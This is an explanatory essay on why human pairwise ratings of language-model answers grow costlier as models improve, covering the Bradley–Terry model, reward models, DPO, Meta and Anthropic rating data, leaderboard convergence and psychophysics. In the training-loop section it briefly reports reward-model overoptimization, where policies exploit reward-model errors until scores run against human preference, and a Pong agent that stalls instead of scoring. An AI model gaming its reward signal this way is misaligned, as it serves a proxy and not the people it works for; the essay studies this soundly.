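# Why it costs people more to tell two strong AI outputs apart as models improve

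## How human comparisons train a language model

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from a large body of existing writing, after which it can continue almost any passage but is not yet very useful as an assistant. Developers therefore train it further in a stage called post-training. For several years, one of the main ingredients of post-training has been human comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect tens of thousands of these choices and turn them into a training signal. They also use such comparisons to rank finished models against one another.

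Choosing between two answers is easy when one is plainly worse. That happens less often with good models, because both answers tend to be long and fluent and to look more or less right. The person choosing needs more time and sometimes more expertise, and the choice is less certain. How much this adds to the cost depends on how developers use the choices.

### The training loop

The method comes from work on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train programs on goals that people can recognise but would struggle to write down as a formula, such as a backflip. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Researchers at OpenAI then applied the idea to text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues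 trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows all sorts of instructions. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues used much the same method to train a chat assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Models have gone through several generations since then, but the basic method is still recognisable.

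Training on human comparisons begins with a model that already gives passable answers. Developers call the model under training the policy. The policy assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a prompt and samples from them, so one prompt can yield many different answers. Developers sample two answers to a prompt and show both to a rater, usually a paid contractor, who picks one. The prompt, the two answers and the choice form a preference pair.

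Next, the developers fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They adjust it until the answers raters chose tend to get higher numbers than those raters rejected.

The next stage, reinforcement learning, needs no raters. The policy repeatedly writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities toward those that score well. This made the method affordable. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their programs' interactions with the game or simulator, because the reward model supplied the feedback on the rest.

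The reward model only approximates human judgement, and optimising a policy strongly against it exposes its errors. Stiennon and colleagues optimised a range of policies against one reward model to different degrees. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With further optimisation, people's preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with those preferences. One safeguard is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from, which keeps its answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

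The other safeguard is to repeat the cycle by sampling new answers from the improved policy, collecting new labels, refitting the reward model, and resuming training. A pair whose two answers both come from the current policy is an on-policy pair. When Christiano and colleagues instead trained a reward model only on comparisons from the start of training, the resulting Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly once a week for about five weeks, each time giving raters the new model.

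In practice, Stiennon and colleagues mixed samples from the current policy with samples from earlier models and with human-written summaries, and most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Even so, as the policy improves, the answers that raters have to tell apart tend to improve too.

### From choices to scores

The rule that links choices to scores dates from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. Suppose answer A has quality r(A) and answer B has quality r(B). The quality gap is Δ = r(A) − r(B), and the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability p that a rater prefers A:

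p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

If Δ = 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37 and p is 1/1.37, or about 0.73, so about 73 out of a hundred raters would pick the better answer. A gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. With no gap, p is 0.5, and a pair with Δ close to zero is a near tie. The units are log-odds, so each extra unit multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 2.7. Chess ratings use the same arithmetic, and by the conversion that Bai and colleagues use, a gap of 1 is about 174 Elo points.

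Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions sufficient for this formula to hold. Every answer has a fixed underlying quality. Each rater perceives that quality with some personal bias, and the difference between a rater's biases on two answers follows a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, Δ is the difference in quality relative to the spread of the raters' biases, so the same difference in quality gives a smaller Δ when raters see it less clearly.

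These are strong assumptions. Nathan Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on post-training, objects that real preferences drift over time, depend on framing, are sometimes circular, and have many dimensions that the method reduces to one number. These are fair objections, but the formula still summarises the choices of crowds reasonably well. Bai and colleagues plotted how often their reward model picked the raters' favourite against the size of its score difference. The model trained on helpfulness data followed the Bradley–Terry curve very closely, while the one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. Christiano and colleagues modified the formula by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the gap. This lowers p at Δ = 1 from 0.73 to about 0.71 and stops it from ever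 passing 0.95.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this rule. Each pair adds a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability that the model currently gives to the rater's choice, and training lowers the total. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer one unit above the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer one unit below.

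This calculation uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to every score leaves every penalty unchanged, so the absolute level of a score has no meaning until someone chooses a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written answers averaged zero. Because a comparison gives information only about the gap between two scores, a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones get the same label, on average, if the gap is the same.

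A reward model also has to learn from very little data about each answer. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare the answers of competing models. It had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, an answer is typically compared with only one other, once. The reward model compensates by learning what good answers have in common and applying that to text it has never seen.

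Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people gave them much more consistently than absolute scores. They also ran a test that removed human inconsistency by using exact scores from the simulator. On the robotics tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons did much better than one that learned from the scores themselves, probably because the scale of the scores varied so widely. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. The case for comparisons therefore rests more on human consistency than on a mathematical advantage. Comparing answers is also easier than writing them. A rater can often see which of two answers is better without being able to write either, which is Lambert's main reason for collecting preference data.

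### DPO, or training without the reward model

Reinforcement learning against a reward model takes a lot of computation. Stiennon and colleagues' larger model needed about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

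The trick is a piece of algebra, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. Fix a reward r and a drift penalty of strength β. The best possible policy π then has a known form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π_ref the reference model from which the policy should not stray too far, and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Turn the equation round and the policy itself implies a reward for every answer. Subtract the rewards of two answers to one prompt and the awkward constant Z(x) cancels, which leaves

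Δ = β · [ log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) ]

DPO puts the reward gap implied by the policy's probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose β is 1, and training has made answer A 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference model while leaving B's probability unchanged. The implied gap is then 1, and the formula predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A. DPO adjusts the policy's probabilities until such predictions fit the raters' choices. This saves a great deal of computing and engineering but requires the same human work as before, since people still have to supply the preference pairs.

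### Where human comparison stands in 2026

Developers now have signals other than human comparisons to train on. Software can check answers that are verifiably right or wrong, such as a sum or a program that must pass a test, and Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. Some labels come from general-purpose language models instead of human raters. Developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge uses to mark a single answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) counts rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision in post-training for tasks without an automatic check.

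Companies still spend a good deal on human judgment. Lambert puts a typical multi-batch contract for human data at around $500,000, with buyers discarding much of the first batches while they work out what they want. He also notes that the company behind Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, reached a yearly revenue rate of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to businesses. But software now handles the tasks with a definite answer, leaving people to judge things such as tone, clarity and the quality of advice, where differences are inherently harder to pin down.

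### What a comparison costs

The cost of having people tell two answers apart is the minutes a rater spends on each label, times the number of labels needed for a reliable verdict, times the rater's hourly rate divided by 60.

The video clips compared in 2017 were cheap to label. Contractors took three to five seconds over each pair, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took roughly five hours and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents a label. Comparing text took longer, even in early work. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries were under 48 tokens (word fragments), or a sentence or two, yet collecting about 65,000 comparisons took "thousands of labeler hours". Even 2,000 hours would average nearly two minutes a comparison, some thirty times as long as for a pair of clips. Raters spent part of that time on a precaution, writing down what each summary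 seemed to mean before they saw the post.

Suppose that a verdict is reliable when a majority vote picks the better answer 95% of the time, and that raters judge independently. A gap of 2 then requires three labels, a gap of 1 requires eleven, and a gap of 0.2, where p is 0.55, requires about 270. Developers don't buy that many labels for one pair of chatbot answers. Stiennon and colleagues usually bought one label per pair because they preferred to spend the effort on more pairs, although the majority choice of three raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for a single rater. The reward model then averages across the whole dataset, so less certain labels increase the number of pairs needed.

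Because the three quantities multiply, modest rises in each can make a verdict much more expensive. If the minutes double, the labels triple and the developer moves to raters who charge twice as much, a verdict costs twelve times what it did. Better models raise all three, for different reasons.

When a policy handles most prompts well, two samples from it differ less in quality, so the probability p that a rater prefers the better one falls toward one half, and it takes more labels to tell which is better. Bai and colleagues saw a version of this in their reward models, which became less accurate when tested only on pairs in which both answers scored above increasingly high thresholds. They attributed the drop partly to good answers having similar scores, partly to the scarcity of very good answers in the training data, and partly to the greater ability it may take to tell sophisticated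 answers apart.

As models improve, their outputs take longer to read and check, so comparing two of them would take more effort even if the gap in quality stayed the same. Christiano and colleagues found that, after the first moments a rater needs to grasp the situation, judging time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the video clip. The same probably holds for long answers full of factual claims. Raters can skip the checking, and Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much of it. They found that the crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work.

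Finally, some outputs are too difficult for the rater to judge. Anyone can check whether a link works, but finding an error deep in a proof takes mathematical knowledge, and extra time does not help a rater who lacks it. The developer can hire someone who has that knowledge, at a higher hourly rate, as long as such a person exists and has the time. Stiennon and colleagues had already considered tasks where people cannot easily judge the output at all, and one approach they mentioned was training other AI systems to help people judge.

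## Why the quality gap between sampled answers shrinks

The quality gap between sampled answers tends to shrink because raters favour good answers and the model learns to produce them more often. How quickly it shrinks depends on the prompt.

### How training narrows the spread

Under a drift penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point, and so do repeated rounds of training. If each round uses the last policy as its reference and the rewards stay the same, two rounds at β = 1 produce exactly the same policy as one round at β = 0.5. Lowering β is therefore a rough way to model training over time.

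Suppose the reference model gives three answers to a prompt equally often, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2 in the log-odds units of the Bradley–Terry model. Two random draws have nine equally likely outcomes. Three have no gap, four have a gap of 1 and two have a gap of 2, so the expected gap is 8/9, or 0.89. At β = 1, the three answers have weights of 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so their probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%, and the expected gap falls to 0.61. At β = 0.5, the best answer has a probability of 87% and the expected gap is 0.26.

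A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry rule, and chooses at random when the answers are equally good, would pick the better answer 69% of the time before training, 63% at β = 1 and 56% at β = 0.5. The rater would still have to read just as much, because equally good answers from a real model are rarely worded the same way.

The policy also improves more slowly as the gap closes. Its average reward in this example rises from 1 to 1.58 and then to 1.85, so the second step gains about half as much as the first. This is because, as 1/β grows, the average reward rises at a rate exactly equal to the variance of the rewards under the current policy, and that variance is half the average squared gap between two draws. So on any one prompt, the policy runs out of room to improve at the same time as it stops producing pairs that raters can easily tell apart.

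The result is different for harder prompts. Suppose the three answers have the same rewards as before, but the reference model gives the worst one 90% of the time, the middle one 9% and the best one 1%. The table shows the expected gap in both cases.

| Strength of drift penalty | Answers equally common | Good answers rare |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| β = 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
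| β = 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

At the start of training, nearly every pair of answers to the hard prompt consists of two poor ones. Training raises the share of good answers, so more pairs contain one good and one bad answer, and the average gap widens. It narrows only once training has eliminated most of the bad answers. By the time most pairs for the easy prompt are nearly tied, the pairs for the hard prompt are at their easiest to tell apart.

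The narrowing in both examples depends on there being a best possible answer. If the rewards followed a bell curve with no upper limit, multiplying it by exp(r/β) would shift the curve toward higher rewards without changing its width, and the expected gap would stay the same however long training went on. A request to convert miles into kilometres clearly has a best possible answer, but it is much less clear that a request for a short story does.

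A result from early chat assistants fits the version without a ceiling. Bai and colleagues found that for much of reinforcement learning, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, a standard measure of how far its probabilities have moved. Rewards that follow a bell curve of constant width would produce exactly that relation. But any spread of rewards produces it while the policy has moved only a little, which is roughly their explanation. The formula alone is not enough to determine how much the gap shrinks in practice, so the ratings matter too.

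### Fourteen weeks of ratings at Meta

The clearest published record comes from Meta's chat models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes fourteen weekly batches of comparisons, 1,418,091 in total. Raters wrote a prompt, read two answers, chose one and marked it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure".

Meta kept having raters compare responses from its newest models. Over the fourteen weeks, the share of pairs marked "negligibly better / unsure" rose, dramatically according to the team, and the share marked "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the models improving, which left raters choosing between "two equally high-quality responses".

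Meta's training method should shrink the gap between sampled answers. For its first few rounds, the team sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one that the reward model scored highest and trained the policy to produce answers like it. If a policy learned to reproduce the best of four draws in the example with three equally common answers, the expected gap would fall from 0.89 to 0.34. Meta also took the two answers from different variants of the model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Those choices should have kept the gap open, but the ratings still drifted toward "unsure".

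Near ties were expensive for Meta because it bought most of its labels when they were most common. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, and the second seven weeks supplied about 80% of all the labels.

Better models are not the only possible cause, because at least three other things changed over the same weeks.

The prompts became harder as Meta asked raters to start with fairly simple requests and work up to complex ones, and the scores that a reward model gave to the sampled answers fell from batch to batch. As the table above shows, harder prompts can widen or narrow the gap. If the model sometimes succeeds, the pairs become easier to separate. If it nearly always fails, raters see two equally poor answers, which would also count as "negligibly better". The falling scores suggest that some of the late near ties may have been between two poor answers, which doesn't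 fit well with Meta's description of two high-quality answers.

The texts also became longer. The average example, including the earlier conversation, grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens, and the average answer grew from 159 to 259, while the number of turns per dialogue stayed near four. A rater comparing longer texts may feel less sure even if the difference in quality is the same. The bottom category includes both raters who see no difference and raters who cannot tell, and the Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a smaller Δ. More time or expertise might help a rater who cannot tell, but it won't create a difference between two equally good answers.

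Finally, Meta recruited more raters as the project grew, and those who stayed became more practised. Newcomers might hesitate to call anything "significantly better", and experienced raters might become harder to impress, so the ratings could have shifted without any change in the answers.

Better models are still probably a large part of the explanation, because the trend runs in the direction the mechanism predicts and appeared even though Meta tried to make the two answers different. But we can't tell from the record how large a part. A cleaner test would have the same raters judge pairs from early and late models on the same prompts, in random order. No laboratory seems to have published comparable round-by-round ratings for its 2025 or 2026 models, so the evidence about current models is indirect.

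### What Anthropic's reward models showed

Bai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion a year before Meta, using a different method. They collected helpfulness comparisons from three successively better sources. The first 44,000 came from an initial assistant trained without reinforcement learning. For the next 52,000, a reward model picked each answer from a group of samples, usually sixteen. The last 22,000 came mainly from models trained with reinforcement learning.

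They then trained a reward model on all three sets and tested how often it picked the same answer as the crowdworkers on pairs it had not seen. It matched their choice on 74% of the pairs from the first source, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. They took this as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart.

A seven-point drop in accuracy can roughly double the number of labels needed. Suppose the reward model were perfect and all pairs from one source had the same gap. An accuracy of 74% would then imply a gap of about 1.05, and 67% would imply about 0.71. A majority vote that picks the better answer 95% of the time would need 11 labels per pair in the first case and 23 in the second.

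This estimate is crude because the assumptions behind it don't quite hold. The reward model had the fewest examples from the third source, so some of the drop may reflect its limited training on very good answers rather than a smaller gap. The figures may also understate the difficulty, because Bai and colleagues left out every comparison in which the crowdworker had expressed the weakest available preference, which would have removed many near ties before the test.

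If the helpfulness scores keep closely matching the Bradley–Terry curve, then when a policy's answers all score about the same, people will also find them about equally helpful. Bai and colleagues therefore expected diminishing returns from further reinforcement learning once a policy scores highly enough.

To address the shortage of very good answers in the training data, they kept collecting comparisons from the latest policy. They worried that reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, which would limit how much could be learned from new comparisons, so they gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, taken from different points in training.

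### Convergence between leading models

Mixing answers from different models is one way to keep the gap open, but it works less well if the models are about equally good, and public leaderboards suggest that the best ones increasingly are. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI's best model scored 1,322 on the Arena leaderboard in early 2023 and Google's scored 1,117. A 205-point lead means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 76% of the time. In the previous year's edition, the best models of the top four companies were within roughly 97 points of each other, so people would prefer the first model's answer to the fourth's about 64% of the time. By March 2026, only 22 points separated the top four companies (Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI), which lowers that figure to 53%.

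The Arena (2026) leaderboard of 18 November 2026 covers 422 models and about 9.2 million votes. The leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 1,526, the tenth scores 1,498 and the fifteenth 1,491. The 35-point gap between first and fifteenth is 0.2 in log-odds, or a 55% preference for the leader. Establishing that preference with the 95% reliability used earlier would take about 270 votes. The leader is only five points ahead of the second model, and confirming that lead in direct comparisons would take about 13,000 votes. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, the best and worst positions that the statistical uncertainty allows.

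Two models can have similar scores even when their individual answers are easy to tell apart, because scores average the results of many requests, while a rater compares two answers to one request. For example, if one model wrote much better code, the other wrote much better letters, and users asked for each equally often, the two could have identical scores even though every vote was easy.

Tie rates would be more informative. Voters on the platform can declare a tie or mark both answers as bad, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. But the leaderboard gives only scores, not the share of ties between leading models, so it can't show whether near ties have become more common at the top. Ties are also ambiguous. The usual arena scheme changes both models' ratings after a draw, and *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) re-examines what a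 draw should mean. If two models both answer a simple sum correctly, the draw may be due more to the easy question than to the models' abilities.

Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a model's standing on the leaderboard may partly reflect adaptation to the platform. If companies tuned their models to please the same voters, the scores would converge even if the models still differed elsewhere. The convergence also hasn't been steady. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, fell from 174 points in May 2023 to 7 in August 2024, then grew back to 49 by March 2026.

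The quality gap also depends on the choice of prompts. Arena recommends its set of expert prompts for telling frontier models apart, which fits the idea that gaps last longer on hard requests than on easy ones.

### Why developers still collect on-policy pairs

Bai and colleagues tested whether a developer should keep using older, easier pairs if those from the latest policy are the hardest to judge. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from their first source and another on the same number split evenly among all three sources, with the same training settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The later comparisons were harder to predict but improved the policy more, at least as part of a mixture.

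*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation based on coverage, which measures how well the sampled answers represent those the ideal policy would give. For the hard prompt from earlier, only 2% of pairs contain the best answer before training, so raters can rarely choose it. At β = 1 the figure is 12%, and at β = 0.5 it is 45%. Each round of training makes the next batch of pairs more informative about the best answers.

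Kim and colleagues compare how many labels a developer needs when using pairs from the original model only and when using on-policy DPO, which draws a new batch from the current policy in every round. With pairs from the original model only, reducing the remaining error in the policy from 10% to 1% takes a hundred times as many labels in the worst case, because the number grows with the inverse square of the error. With on-policy DPO, it takes only twice as many, because the number grows with the logarithm of the inverse error.

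The proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, that the policy has a simple mathematical form, and that every batch is large enough. In experiments on language models, on-policy DPO also outperformed DPO on fixed data and improved steadily from round to round.

These results measure the number of labels, not the time people spend on them. The theory allows for raters who choose almost at random when two answers are nearly equal, but not for raters who spend ten minutes on such a pair and one minute on an obvious one. If labels for the latest policy's answers took several times as long, the advantage would be smaller, but it would probably not disappear where the developer wants high accuracy, because the gap between the two label counts grows so large.

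Some of the gains attributed to fresh answers may also have other causes. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) compared ordinary DPO with an iterative version on two small models, using the same initial comparisons for both methods. The iterative version did better at both model sizes, although it received no new human information, because a preference model trained on those initial comparisons labelled all the new answers.

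Zhang and colleagues propose that the gain from iterative DPO comes from the preference model itself, which estimated the true preferences more accurately than the policy trained with ordinary DPO did. When they passed this model's estimates to the policy without generating any new answers, they matched iterative DPO and cut training time by about 42%. They still think a policy probably benefits from learning from its own answers, but their experiment shows that a developer can get much of the gain from the pairs it already has.

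Iterative DPO also trains on selected pairs rather than two random samples. In the version that Zhang and colleagues describe, the policy writes several answers to each prompt and the preference model selects the best and the worst. This selection widens the quality gap before training begins, so the method's success is not evidence that ordinary near ties are useful.

Repeated rounds can also go wrong when the labels contain mistakes. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of iterative DPO on a model with about three billion parameters. A separate reward model chose between the answers, and they reversed 10% of its choices at random. The policy was best after the second round and got worse in the third. Fu and Xue attribute this to errors that accumulated because each round used the previous policy as its reference and inherited its mistakes. The decline was smaller when they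 used a blend of policies from several rounds as the reference.

It is hard to say how this carries over to human raters. The experiment's random reversals affected obvious pairs as often as close ones, whereas people make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where choosing the wrong answer does less damage. This suggests that training on human labels could keep working for more rounds. But the experiment's error rate stayed at 10%, while the error rate of human raters would rise from round to round as the answers became harder to tell apart.

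## How small a quality difference people can detect

As a policy's answers get closer in quality, raters choose the worse one more often. The size of the increase depends on how small a difference people can detect. Psychologists have studied this since the nineteenth century, first with weights, tones and lights. Much of the mathematics of preference data grew out of their field, psychophysics, which relates physical differences to the differences people perceive.

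### Weights and the just noticeable difference

In the first half of the nineteenth century, the German physiologist Ernst Weber had people compare pairs of weights and pairs of lines. He found that the smallest difference people notice grows in proportion to the size of what they are judging. Dzhafarov and Colonius describe this regularity, known as Weber's law, as an empirical generalisation and not yet a theory. In an example from Maes (2020), *Statistical mechanical foundation of Weber-Fechner laws*, a person who can only just tell 100 grams from 108 needs a difference of about 80 grams at one kilogram.

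Gustav Fechner turned this into a scale of sensation in 1860. One way to build such a scale is to treat every barely noticeable difference as a step of equal size. If a step is 8%, about 30 steps lead from 100 grams to one kilogram, and another 30 lead from one kilogram to ten. Equal ratios take equal numbers of steps, so sensation grows with the logarithm of the weight:

perceived intensity = K · log(I / I₀)

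Here I is the physical intensity, I₀ the weakest intensity that a person can perceive, and K a constant.

The law is only approximate. *On Iverson's law of similarity* (Gselmann, Doble and Hsu, 2025) reports that deviations are common across the senses. For the loudness of pure tones, researchers often use a "near-miss" version, in which the intensity that people judge to be greater grows as a power of the original intensity, with an exponent close to 1. With an exponent of 0.99 instead of 1, a person in the weights example would need a difference of only 55 grams at one kilogram, not 80.

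There is no sharp threshold below which people perceive nothing, although the phrase "just noticeable difference" suggests one. If the same person compares the same two weights many times, the answers vary. Suppose this person picks the heavier weight 75% of the time when the difference is 8 grams. If the errors follow a bell curve, the person would pick the heavier weight about 53% of the time when the difference is 1 gram and about 91% of the time when it is 16 grams.

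A psychometric curve plots the share of correct choices against the size of the difference. It starts at 50%, because someone who perceives no difference still guesses right half the time, and flattens out near 100%. Researchers often define the just noticeable difference as the difference at which 75% of choices are correct, halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy.

The Bradley–Terry model is also a psychometric curve, with quality in place of weight. At a gap of 1.1 log-odds, or about 191 Elo points, it predicts that people will pick the better option 75% of the time, which is the threshold for a just noticeable difference. The first and fifteenth models on Arena's leaderboard are 35 points apart, less than a fifth of a just noticeable difference.

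### From weights to handwriting

An experimenter can use a scale to check a judgment about weights, but qualities such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings have no physical unit. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, proposed a way to measure such qualities.

Each specimen evokes a value in the observer, and that value fluctuates from one occasion to the next. For any one specimen, the values form a bell curve around a typical value, S. The width of the curve, σ, is large if the specimen is ambiguous and small if it is easy to judge. An observer who compares two specimens picks the one that has the higher value at that moment. The probability of picking A over B is then

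p = Φ( (S_A − S_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations.

Consider the case where two specimens each have a spread of 1 and their typical values differ by 1. If their fluctuations are unrelated, the observer picks the better one 76% of the time. An observer in a generous mood may see both specimens as better than usual, which makes r, the correlation between the fluctuations, positive. This shared error cancels out in a comparison, and with r at 0.5 the figure rises to 84%. That is probably one reason why people compare things more consistently than they score them one at a time. Contrast can make r negative, if one very fine specimen makes the other look worse. Thurstone thought both effects were small for complex material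 such as handwriting and set r to zero.

Thurstone's model is closely related to the Bradley–Terry model. Sun and colleagues show that replacing his bell curves with Gumbel distributions, which are slightly lopsided, gives the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report that the two models usually fit data almost equally well. If both give the better output a 75% chance of being picked at one just noticeable difference, Thurstone's model gives it 91% at two and 98% at three, while the Bradley–Terry model gives 90% and 96%. Hamilton and colleagues also note that Ernst Zermelo worked out the Bradley–Terry rule for chess in 1928, a quarter of a century before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

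The rule can also be written in an older form that shows its connection to Weber's law. Each item has a positive worth, π, and A beats B with probability π_A / (π_A + π_B). This probability depends only on the ratio of the two worths, just as the chance of telling two weights apart depends only on their ratio under Weber's law. The quality score r(A) that a reward model learns is the logarithm of π_A, so equal ratios of worth become equal differences in score, as on Fechner's scale.

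Thurstone's version lets some items be more ambiguous than others, which the ordinary Bradley–Terry model does not. He explored the consequences in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927). Suppose specimens A and B are easy to judge, and judges prefer B to A 90% or 95% of the time. Specimen C is as good as B on average, but judges vary widely in how good they think it is. They might prefer C to A only 70% or 80% of the time, even though the average difference in quality is the same.

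Unequal quality gaps can also produce equal preference rates. In another of Thurstone's examples, judges prefer B to A 71% of the time, and C to B just as often, even though the second gap is 1.5 times as large as the first. The rates are equal because C is more ambiguous.

Thurstone doubted that equal vote shares meant equal differences in quality for English compositions, because he thought the compositions might differ too much in ambiguity. The same doubt applies to a language model's answers, since raters' judgments may vary much more for a long piece of advice than for a short factual reply.

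### Lapses

Even when one answer is plainly better, raters sometimes choose the other because they lose concentration, click the wrong button or misread the instructions. Psychophysicists call these errors lapses. They occur however large the quality gap is, so the psychometric curve levels off below 100%.

If a rater answers at random on a share λ of pairs, the lapse rate, the chance of picking the better answer becomes

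λ/2 + (1 − λ) · p

where p is the chance without lapses. The first term is there because half of the random answers are right by luck. The 10% rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed gives a ceiling of 95%.

Lapses increase the number of labels needed for every comparison. At a gap of 0.2, a lapse rate of 10% lowers the chance of a correct choice from 55% to 54.5%. The developer then needs about 330 labels instead of about 270 for the majority to be right 95% of the time. At a gap of 3, the same lapse rate means the developer needs three labels instead of one.

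Raters' lapses can also distort a reward model. If the model scores one answer six units above another and the rater picks the worse one by mistake, the training penalty is 6.0, compared with 0.69 for either choice when the model scores the two answers equally. Training to reduce such large penalties pulls the scores of obviously good and bad answers together. Including a 10% lapse rate in the training formula caps the penalty at 3.0.

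A developer can estimate the lapse rate, the share of comparisons that raters answer at random, by mixing in pairs with an obvious winner. If raters get 5% of these wrong, the lapse rate is about 10%, because random answers are wrong only half the time. Near ties can't be used for this estimate, because a lapse on a near tie looks the same as an honest error. Researchers who run listening and viewing tests have the same problem, and *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) examines how well different methods of selecting pairs work when raters make random errors and differ in expertise.

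### From accuracy to agreement

In an experiment with weights, the researcher knows which weight is heavier. Chatbot developers usually don't know which of two answers is better, so they cannot measure p directly. They can instead have two people judge the same pair and measure how often the two judges agree.

Suppose that two raters judge independently and each picks the better answer with probability p. Both pick the better one with probability p², and both pick the worse one with probability (1 − p)². The agreement rate is therefore

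p² + (1 − p)²

The table gives this rate at four levels of accuracy, along with the quality gap each implies under the Bradley–Terry model and the number of labels needed for a majority vote to be right 95% of the time.

| Chance of picking the better answer (p) | Quality gap (Δ) | Agreement rate | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.82 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.63 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.52 | about 65 |
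| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.51 | about 270 |

At exactly one just noticeable difference, then, two raters agree only 63% of the time, although each is right 75% of the time.

Two raters agree with probability ½ + 2(p − ½)², where p is each rater's accuracy. As p approaches ½, agreement falls toward 50% much faster than accuracy does, so agreement is a poor way to distinguish one near tie from another. When p is 0.55, two raters agree 50.5% of the time, and showing that this is better than chance would take about 27,000 pairs with two labels each.

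Very different datasets can also have the same average agreement rate. If raters agree on 70% of pairs and every pair has the same quality gap, each rater picks the better output about 82% of the time and no pair is a near tie. But raters would also agree on about 70% of pairs if they were right 95% of the time on half of them and the rest were near ties on which they guessed.

Lapses lower agreement even on obvious pairs. If they cap each rater's accuracy at 95%, two raters can agree at most 90.5% of the time. Shared habits, such as a tendency to choose the longer answer, make raters agree more often than the formula implies without making them right more often.

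### When answers excel in different ways

The quality of handwriting or text has no physical unit, and a specimen can be good in more than one way. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone allowed that the scale behind people's judgments might have several dimensions. He also argued that a position on that scale is not a magnitude, so one specimen cannot be twice as good as another.

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, illustrate the problem with two copies of an image, one blurred and one grainy. Anyone can see that the copies differ, but people may find them about equally far from a perfect image. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk therefore measure image quality in "just objectionable differences", using the same 75% rule, and use "just noticeable differences" only for whether people can tell two images apart.

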